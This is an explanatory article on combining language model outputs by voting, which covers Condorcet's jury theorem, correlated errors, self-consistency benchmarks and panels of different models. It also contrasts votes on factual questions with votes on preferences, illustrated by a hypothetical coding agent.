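# Voting on Facts and Voting on Preferences in AI Systems

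## What is being combined when a model's outputs are put to a vote?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and most of today's AI assistants and agents run on one. It may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Developers make use of this by asking one model many times, or asking several models, and acting on the most frequent answer. The idea comes from juries and elections, which have two bodies of theory dating back to the eighteenth century. One deals with votes on matters that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime. The other deals with votes on what to do or what to favour, where people want different things and there is no right answer. AI systems can take both kinds of vote with the same few lines of code.

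### Why one model gives several answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. A different token early on can change everything after it, so two attempts at the same calculation may start with different methods and end with different numbers. An output drawn this way is called a *sample*.

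A model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent an open model the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The responses differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When He fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

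When a model's outputs are put to a vote, each output is a draw from the same probability distribution, whereas human voters each have their own history. Counting the outputs is a way of estimating that distribution.

### What the count measures

*Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to return the most frequent final answer. This is strictly a plurality rule, since a majority means more than half of the votes, but AI researchers commonly call both "majority voting". As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's *modal answer*, the one it gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

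Zhang and Amini illustrate this with a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, which asks how many paths cross an 8 × 8 grid with exactly four changes of direction. They drew 25 samples from each of two models. The votes were as follows.

| | 294 (correct) | 810 | 1225 | Ten other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
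| Both together | 16 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

Voting within each model gives a wrong number, but pooling the votes gives the right one, because the correct answer comes second in both models and their most common wrong answers differ. The margins are only one and two votes, so another 25 samples could easily change the order, and the example was chosen to make a point. Still, it shows that voting over several models is a different operation from voting over many samples of one model. More samples from Gemma can only show more precisely what Gemma tends to answer, whereas adding a second model changes the distribution the votes come from.

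Votes need not count equally. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) weight the votes of nine small models by reliability. They assume that every question has a hidden true answer and estimate each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the models, without an answer key. A model that turns out to be less reliable than random guessing among the candidate answers gets a negative weight, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer. This makes sense if the question has a true answer. It would be absurd in a vote on what to plant in a shared garden, where it is no evidence against roses if one neighbour keeps asking for them when the others want beans.

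Before counting votes, someone has to decide which outputs count as the same vote. This is easy when the outputs are numbers. It is harder with *agents*, systems in which a model takes actions such as clicking, typing or running code, and chooses each next action based on what happened before. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had an agent sample several candidate actions at each step on a website and carry out the most frequent one. They used another model to group candidates that meant the same thing in different words, such as "N/A" and "Not found". Even so, on a benchmark of long tasks on real websites, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate per step to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues think the likely reason is that votes for the same action were split among several wordings. They ran this benchmark only once, so the size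 of the drop is uncertain.

### Where agent systems vote

Some systems vote only on final answers, while others vote on each step along the way. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions that agents answer from a large collection of documents, the researchers ran each agent four times from start to finish and took the most common final answer, choosing at random when all answers were equally common. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, at a size that takes just over a million moves. Their system voted on every move, sampling until one candidate led all others by a fixed number of votes, and finished without a mistake.

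*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, also uses voting to grade an agent's behaviour, with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The panel was chosen from all ten possible trios of five judges after a comparison on 243 calibration cases, where it reached 74.7% accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires a reference grade for each case to compare with the panel's grade.

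The practice is perhaps most settled in software repair. Given a bug report, an agent writes several candidate *patches*, or sets of changes to the code, and must submit one. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, found that systems commonly choose by majority vote among the patches that pass testing. *Agentless* (2024), an early example, removes formatting differences, groups the patches that are then equivalent, and submits one from the largest group. Voting alone correctly fixed 77 issues (25.67%). Filtering with the program's existing tests raised that to 81, and tests that the system wrote to reproduce the bug raised it to as many as 96.

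Jiang and colleagues point out that voting ignores what a patch contains and rewards whatever the underlying model is biased toward. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of systems that compete on a well-known repair benchmark, the makers of TRAE gave up plain majority voting when results got worse with more samples. TRAE now groups patches by the structure of their code, has one or more other agents pick the patch most likely to be correct, and combines their picks with another vote.

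### Two votes by one software agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a report that its online shop charges some customers twice. The agent writes a patch. To decide whether the patch works, it samples a yes-or-no answer from its model nine times, and seven of the answers are yes.

This is a *question of fact*, meaning that its correct answer doesn't depend on the votes. Either the shop still charges people twice or it doesn't, and all nine samples could be wrong. It may take some time to find out. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which patches passed every test but still behaved differently from the developers' own fix, because the tests covered only part of what the program does. The question has an answer even before anyone finds it, and the next customer's bank statement may reveal it.

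The agent now has six hours of paid computing time left. It could use them to make the shop's code faster, more secure or easier for people to read. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and nobody there has ranked these three aims. The agent draws nine samples again. Four favour speed, three security and two readability, so speed wins.

The second vote is on a *question of preference*, a choice or ranking for which no answer is correct independently of someone's values. The company could not run a test to show that the four samples were right and the other five wrong. Samples can be mistaken about relevant facts, such as how many milliseconds a rewrite would save or whether the login page has a known security hole. But someone who knew all the relevant facts would still have to weigh a faster page against a safer one.

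Real decisions often mix the two kinds. The philosopher Christian List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives the example of the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. Whether a second chamber would stabilise the regime was a question about cause and effect. Whether stabilising the regime was desirable was a question of value, and List writes that this premise "does not, on all accounts, have an independent truth value". The phrase "on all accounts" is needed because some philosophers hold that questions of value have correct answers.

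Both of the agent's votes show how often its model gives each answer to the prompt. The seven-to-two result may also be evidence about the shop's billing code. The four-three-two result is not evidence of any comparable fact outside the model, unless the model has somehow learned what this company wants.

### Accuracy and coherence

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a system answers correctly. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, so it applies to votes on facts but has no obvious meaning for votes on preferences.

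A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. For a model, the word here describes a pattern in its choices, without implying feelings or wants behind them. Preferences are *transitive* if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, an agent that ranks speed above security and security above readability should rank speed above readability. If it ranks readability above speed instead, its preferences form a *cycle*, in which each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. *Coherent preferences* are choices that fit together across options and occasions, and they must at least be transitive.

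Cyclic preferences matter because an agent that has them can trade in a circle and pay at every step. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor with cyclic preferences over three job contracts pays the dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this simple version, but Gustafsson constructs another, with the trades in a different order, that works even on agents that look ahead.

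The software agent would lose hours. It might begin rewriting for speed, drop that for readability, drop readability for security and then return to speed, with less of the six hours left each time. None of these choices looks wrong on its own. The incoherence shows up only when someone compares several choices, so no one could detect it from the one vote that speed won.

List sets two standards for a group's judgments. They meet the *correspondence challenge* when they match the facts, and the *coherence challenge* when they fit together, which at a minimum means that they do not contradict one another. (List earlier called these the knowledge challenge and the rationality challenge.) List holds that both matter, and that accuracy on some judgments would not make up for certain failures of coherence. The correspondence challenge applies directly to the vote on the patch. The vote on the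 six hours seems to have no facts to match, so the main test left is whether it coheres with the agent's other choices.

Fairness gives people a good reason to vote even on a question that has no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that works for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to voters who change sides. The last condition means that when someone switches to an option, the result never moves away from that option, and if the vote was tied before, that option now wins. Equal treatment matters a great deal for citizens, but nine samples from one model have no obvious claim to it, so the fairness argument is much weaker when the voters are draws from a single distribution.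 It may be stronger when the voters are different models that act for different people.

Both standards originate in the study of voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published an *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions, which contains both the jury theorem and the voting paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The jury theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. In the voting paradox, majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's preferences do. Condorcet had human voters in mind, but his results raise two questions about AI systems. The first is when, and by how much, a vote over a model's outputs brings the verdict closer to the truth. The second is how far any gain in accuracy from voting counts as evidence that the system's preferences are coherent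 in decisions that have no correct answer.

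## When does voting make answers more accurate?

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, and it rests on three assumptions. First, one of the answers is correct, whatever the voters think. Second, each voter has the same *competence*, or probability of voting correctly, and it is above one half. Third, the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

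### From one voter to a hundred

Let n be the number of voters, an odd number so that there are no ties, and let p be their competence. The probability that exactly k of them are correct is C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The majority is correct when k is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of these terms:

majority accuracy = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

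With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and for voters who are right only 40% of the time.

| Voters | Majority accuracy, competence 0.6 | Majority accuracy, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
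| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Accuracy approaches 100% in the middle column because of the law of large numbers. As the number of independent votes grows, the share of correct votes tends toward p. With 101 voters and p = 0.6, that share averages 60% and typically varies by about 5 percentage points, so it seldom drops below half. With 1,001 voters, it typically varies by about 1.5 points, and a wrong majority is almost impossible.

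This explains what happens in very large groups, but not why each addition helps. For that, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, add two voters to a group of odd size. The newcomers can change the verdict only if a single vote separated the two sides. If the correct side led by one, the newcomers spoil the verdict when both are wrong. If it trailed by one, they rescue the verdict when both are right. Taking into account how likely each of these splits is, the change in accuracy comes to

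C(n,m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1), where m = (n − 1)/2.

When competence p is 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the group's accuracy by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, from 60% to 64.8%. Only the factor 2p − 1 can be negative, which happens when p is below one half. Every extra pair of voters then makes the group less accurate, as in the right-hand column.

Competence also determines how quickly a majority becomes reliable as voters are added. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a standard bound showing that when p is above one half, a majority of n voters is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). The bound depends on the square of p − ½, so a group with competence 0.51 needs roughly a hundred times as many voters as a group with competence 0.6 to reach the same reliability. Even so, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) report in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that a majority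 of 100,000 voters with competence 0.51 would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this absurdly high figure as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions.

Once the votes are in, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each voter's competence and d is the margin in votes. Fourteen voters of competence 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. The software agent described earlier got seven yes votes and two no votes on its patch. If its competence on that question is 0.6, the majority is about 88% likely to be right. A result of 53 to 48 would be equally strong evidence, because the margin is also five votes.

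The difficulty is knowing whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that a 60–40 split suggests that voters' average competence, or chance of being right, is either 0.6 or 0.4, and one still has to decide which.

### More than two answers

Many questions put to language models have more than two possible answers, and often no answer gets half the votes. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Votes must still be independent, but each voter only needs to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the group grows.

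A group can therefore be accurate even when its voters' competence is well below one half. In one of their calculations, each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.35, one wrong option with probability 0.2 and the other three with probability 0.15 each. A group of 101 such voters picks the correct option 97.4% of the time, while a group of 1,001 voters with competence 0.51 in a two-way vote is right only 73.7% of the time. The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival matters more than how many votes it gets.

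Voting is more likely to improve accuracy when the wrong answers differ from one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) note in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that sound derivations in mathematics end in the same number, while faulty ones can end in many different numbers. The correct answer can then win the vote even if most samples are wrong. But if a model tends to make the same mistake, the wrong votes go mostly to one competing answer.

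### Many samples of one model

Independence looks easy to achieve with a language model, since one sample doesn't affect the next. Repeated samples for the same question are like tosses of one coin.

The probability of a correct answer varies from question to question. Voting selects the most common answer, which is correct on some questions and a particular mistake on others.

The number of samples this takes depends on how far the model's most likely answer leads the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if a model has A possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by g in probability, then a vote over K samples returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)exp(−Kg²/2). In the grid problem described earlier, Gemma's most common wrong answer beat the correct one by one vote out of 25. If that four-point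 lead reflects the model's true probabilities and there are 13 possible answers, the formula guarantees that the wrong answer has at least a 95% chance of winning after about 6,900 samples. The bound is conservative, and far fewer samples would probably be enough.

A model's accuracy on a set of questions depends on how many questions of each kind the set contains. Suppose a set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model's competence is 0.8 on 70 of them and 0.2 on the other 30.

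| Samples per question | Accuracy on the 70 | Accuracy on the 30 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 67.7% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 70.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Voting accuracy never exceeds 70%, however many samples are taken. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling", the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Applying the jury theorem to the average competence of 0.62 would wrongly give an accuracy of about 99% for 101 samples.

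A large margin doesn't help to identify the misleading questions. In this example, a seven-to-two vote and a nine-to-nothing vote are each right 70% of the time, because the 30 misleading questions are as likely to produce lopsided wrong votes as the other 70 are to produce lopsided right ones. With a competence of 0.8, the margin formula would have given 99.9% for the seven-to-two vote. Reversing the verdicts on the 30 misleading questions would bring accuracy to 100%, but the votes don't contain the information needed to identify them.

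### How many independent voters are the samples worth?

Samples can be independent on each question and still have *correlated errors* across the set, meaning that they are wrong on the same questions more often than independent voters would be. In the example, a sample on a randomly chosen question is wrong 38% of the time. If that sample is wrong, though, the question is probably one of the 30, and a second sample on the same question is wrong 58% of the time. The errors are correlated because the samples answer the same question, even though they don't influence one another.

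Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate the error correlation r between samples of one model as the variance of competence across questions, divided by P(1 − P), where P is the average competence. r is 0 if competence is the same on every question, and 1 if all samples give the same verdict on any given question, whether right or wrong. In the example, r is 0.0756/0.2356, or about 0.32.

They then use a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of voters:

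effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as that of the n correlated voters. When r is 0.32, five samples are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters, and 25 are equivalent to 2.9. The effective number stays below 1/r for any n, or about 3.1 here. If r were 0.78, the average that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, the limit would be below 1.3.

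The effective number is only a rough guide to accuracy. Three independent voters with competence 0.62 would be right 67.7% of the time, less than the 70% that unlimited samples reach in the example.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove that, for questions with two possible answers, unlimited voting raises or lowers accuracy by at most 2P(1 − P)(1 − r). On a single question with competence p, unlimited voting raises accuracy from p to 1 if p is above one half, and lowers it from p to 0 if p is below. The size of the change is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging 2p(1 − p) over all the questions gives the bound.

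In the example, the bound is 32 percentage points and the actual gain is 8. Voting adds 14 points on the 70 questions and takes away 6 on the other 30. The bound is loose here partly because it treats gains and losses alike, so it cannot show whether voting will help or hurt. It does show that there is little to gain when r is close to 1. The proof doesn't apply to questions with more than two possible answers. If a model chose the correct answer with probability 0.35 on every question and this was always its modal answer, unlimited voting would add 65 points, but the formula would allow only 45.5.

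### Committees of different models

Asking several models replaces one coin with several. Their errors can still be correlated, since models may have learned from similar data or may find the same questions hard. A common way to represent this is the *one-factor model*, which Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply to committees of language models. Each voter gets a score

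Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e

where W is a random number that all the voters share and e is a random number private to each voter. Both follow the standard bell curve. A vote is correct if its score falls below a cutoff, chosen so that each voter is correct with probability p. A high value of W stands for a question that misleads everyone. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two voters' scores. It differs from r, the correlation between their being right or wrong. For voters with competence of one half, for instance, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to an r of one third.

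As the committee grows, the private parts average out but W remains. A very large majority is wrong exactly when W is high enough to push more than half of the voters over the cutoff. That happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This error rate is above zero whenever ρ is. With competence 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, an unlimited committee is wrong 11.7% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. With competence 0.6 and the same ρ, an unlimited committee is right 64.0% of the time, slightly less often than three independent voters. As ρ approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size becomes no better than a single member.

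A better way of counting the votes would not remove this error. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) consider the best possible rule for inferring the correct answer from the votes, which makes full use of the error probabilities. If all pairs of voters are equally correlated, this rule has the same minimum error rate. To do better, the committee needs members whose errors are less alike, or information other than votes.

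Real committees also have members of unequal competence, which can make a majority vote less accurate than the best member alone, even when errors are uncorrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Suppose one voter has competence 0.9 and two others have 0.6. A majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best voter alone. Weighting the votes by competence solves this problem when the competences are known. In this example, the best voter would get enough weight to overrule the other two.

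### The trouble with assuming both independence and competence

The same difficulty arises with human voters, even if they never speak to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists, separately, whether a recession is coming. The economists read the same published figures and rely on similar theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake, and adding more economists who read the same figures will not help.

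One way to restore independence is to hold these common causes fixed. Given the figures, the theories and everything else the economists share, one economist's mistake gives no further information about another's. But the assumption of competence must then hold for those particular figures. Economists who are right on most questions of this kind may still be wrong more often than right when the figures are misleading.

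In *Jury Theorems*, a later handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann give a courtroom example. Jurors may be right in most cases, but almost every juror will be wrong if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. Averaged over all cases, the jurors are competent but their errors are correlated. Their votes may be independent within this one case, but here the jurors are not competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that competence and independence are almost never justified together, because each is plausible only under a reading of "probability" that makes the other implausible.

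The 100 questions have the same structure. The model's competence averages 0.62 over the whole set, but its errors are correlated. Its samples are independent when each question is considered separately, but its competence is 0.2 on 30 of the questions. Neither description satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions, so its guarantee of near-certainty doesn't apply.

### Large groups are fallible but usually better

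Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones. Votes need to be independent only when the problem is held fixed, including all common causes of the votes. Competence may vary between problems and sometimes fall below one half, but it must *tend to exceed* one half. This means that a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, one of 0.8 at least as common as one of 0.2, and so on for every pair of values equally far from one half.

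They prove that, under these assumptions, a larger group is at least as accurate as a smaller one, and usually more accurate. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. This limit is below 100% unless competence is above one half on every problem. The set of 100 questions meets the condition because a competence of 0.8 is more common there than 0.2. The theorem gives the same 70% limit for this set as before. The one-factor model also meets the condition whenever p is above one half.

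Competence can have more than two levels. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) considers competence that follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If average competence is above one half, a very large group is always more accurate than one voter, though not infallible. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2 has an average of 0.6, and the group's accuracy approaches 68.75% as the group grows.

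Another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples shows that the condition on competence is needed. Half of the problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with competence 0.49. Average competence is 0.74, higher than in the set of 100 questions. But competence does not tend to exceed one half, because half of the problems have a competence of 0.49 and none have a competence of 0.51.

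| Voters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 101 | 71% |
| 1,001 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

The decline is slow because 0.49 is so close to one half. It takes thousands of votes to make the wrong answer a near-certain winner, and taking only a few votes would do almost no harm. The error correlation in this example is about 0.32, nearly the same as in the set of 100 questions, where voting raised accuracy by 8 points, so the correlation alone cannot show whether voting will help. That depends on how many questions the model gets wrong more often than right, and by how much.

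The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one possible exception to the rule that large groups stay fallible. Sometimes each voter can produce new evidence instead of interpreting what everyone already has, as when several doctors each run their own test for a virus. If the tests err independently, and each is more often right than wrong whether or not the patient has the virus, the majority of a large group can be almost certain to be right. This can still fail if something about the patient skews every test in the same way.

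Nine more samples from the agent trying to fix the online shop would all be based on the same patch and bug report. If the report doesn't mention that only customers who pay by gift card are charged twice, every sample will lack that information. A single test charge to a gift card might reveal the problem.

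## How much accuracy does voting add to language models?

In published experiments, voting has raised language models' accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, but has also lowered it by several points. The largest gains came when models from 2022 worked through arithmetic problems step by step. Models that answer immediately usually gain almost nothing from voting, and a panel of different models usually does worse than its best member.

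### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known form of voting, *self-consistency*, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question and returned the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The usual method had been to generate a single output by taking the most likely token at every step. The table compares the two methods for the smallest and largest models they tested, UL2 with 20 billion *parameters* (the numbers that a model learns in training) and PaLM with 540 billion.

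| Benchmark | UL2: single answer → vote of 40 | PaLM: single answer → vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1% → 7.3% | 56.5% → 74.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.9% → 49.5% | 85.2% → 88.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no commonsense questions) | 53.3% → 54.9% | 75.3% → 81.6% |
| Coin flips (is the coin still heads up?) | 50.4% → 50.5% | 88.2% → 91.2% |

Voting improved UL2's accuracy on GSM8K even though its single answers were right only 4% of the time. List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem allows for this when wrong answers are spread out enough that each one is less likely than the right answer.

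A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Voting still helped PaLM on both sets of yes-or-no questions, where its single answers were right well over half the time. UL2 did no better than chance on the coin-flip questions, with or without voting.

### Stronger models leave less to correct

Later models make few mistakes on these benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. With 20 samples, the smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several documents. That gain is one question out of the 250 Loo used. With 15 samples, the larger model, Pro, went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

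Loo concludes that such gains rarely justify 15 or 20 times the cost. But on MATH-500, voting cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, removing four-fifths of the errors. Someone who needs a few important calculations to be right might find that worth paying for.

Comparing raw gains across models can mislead for the same reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from eight open models, four of which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started much closer to 100%, and both groups closed about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

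Weak models still benefit from voting in most cases. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that five votes raised small models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth. In that case, voting corrected the model's answer on 4% of the problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 7%. Even where voting helped overall, it turned at least 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

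### Quick answers hardly vary

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested voting with up to 30 samples from each of 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their prompts asked for the answer first and then a short explanation. For 11 of the models, going from one sample to 30 changed accuracy by at most 1.0 point in either direction.

The other two models, which reason before they answer whatever the prompt asks for, gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. The errors in their samples were also less correlated, at 0.66 on average against 0.81 for the other 11 models. But these two were also the strongest models in the experiment, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not ask the other 11 to reason first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The results are consistent with what Wang and colleagues found with chain-of-thought prompts.

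Raising the sampling temperature does not make up for a lack of reasoning. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for one model, at least one of 30 samples was right more often, but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let team members read one another's answers and revise their own. With five members, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9% over three rounds. But the number of teammates made almost no difference: the gain was 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 with 29. They think much of the gain came from the chance to reason before settling on an answer.

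A model's repeated verdicts on other people's work vary just as little. Li and Hai asked 28 models to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between the hidden scores behind its votes (the ρ of the one-factor model) was 1.00, and a majority vote of three lowered their measure of costly errors by only 0.001. The nine votes on the online shop's patch are verdicts of this kind, and for most of the models tested, nine such votes would carry little more information than one.

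Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), the most sceptical of these researchers, also asked models for quick answers of just one word, such as yes or no. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, they drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models. The questions covered reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense, expert knowledge (the yes-or-no questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam) and forecasts of events after the models' training.

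| Model | BoolQ: one sample | BoolQ: majority of 25 | Humanity's Last Exam: one sample | Humanity's Last Exam: majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Besides plain majority voting, the paper tested choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting them by how popular the model expected its answer to be. A fifth rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted. This rule can find the right answer when only a minority of experts know it, if those experts also know that most people will get it wrong. None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample,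 and neither did pooling all 125 votes from the five models. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as chance.

The experiment used only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the other sets. The 95% intervals for the BoolQ majorities are 15 to 19 points wide, so a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. On Humanity's Last Exam, single samples did much worse than a coin toss, so the jury theorem gives no reason to expect a majority to help there. The samples also varied very little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

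Denisov-Blanch and colleagues show convincingly that polling a model for one-word answers is a poor way to find out whether something is true. Their result doesn't apply to samples that each contain a separate chain of reasoning. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently the version of the same study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, suggests that agreement could still be a warning sign that a question needs further checking.

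### Averaging estimates

When a factual question asks for a quantity, a group can average its estimates instead of voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with ten of their models on 529 *Fermi problems*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody has looked up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high counts as an error of one.

Averaging five estimates from the same model reduced the error by only about 6%, and averaging 30 did little better. About 87% of the squared error was bias shared by all of a model's estimates for a question. If a model's estimate of the number of piano tuners in a city is ten times too high, its next estimate will usually be about ten times too high as well.

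Mixing models worked better here. A team of five models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 28), compared with 1.80 (a factor of about 63) for the best of the five. One model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, which cannot happen with votes for a wrong multiple-choice option. The benchmark is unreliable, since the reference answers to about a quarter of the problems look implausible, but leaving those problems out did not change the pattern.

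### Panels of different models

On questions with a single right answer, a panel is usually more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. For the panels on Colombian law and sentence pairs, the average in the table is the mean of the members' published accuracies.

| Panel | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models of mixed strength, five benchmarks (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
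| 5 models of similar size, five benchmarks (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 31.9% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 9 models, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The figures on Colombian law come from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options and gave each model one vote. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time, and the weakest 57.7%. Only four models were more accurate than the majority vote. Taking the vote is therefore better than picking a model at random, but someone with an answer key for a few hundred similar questions could find the best model and use that.

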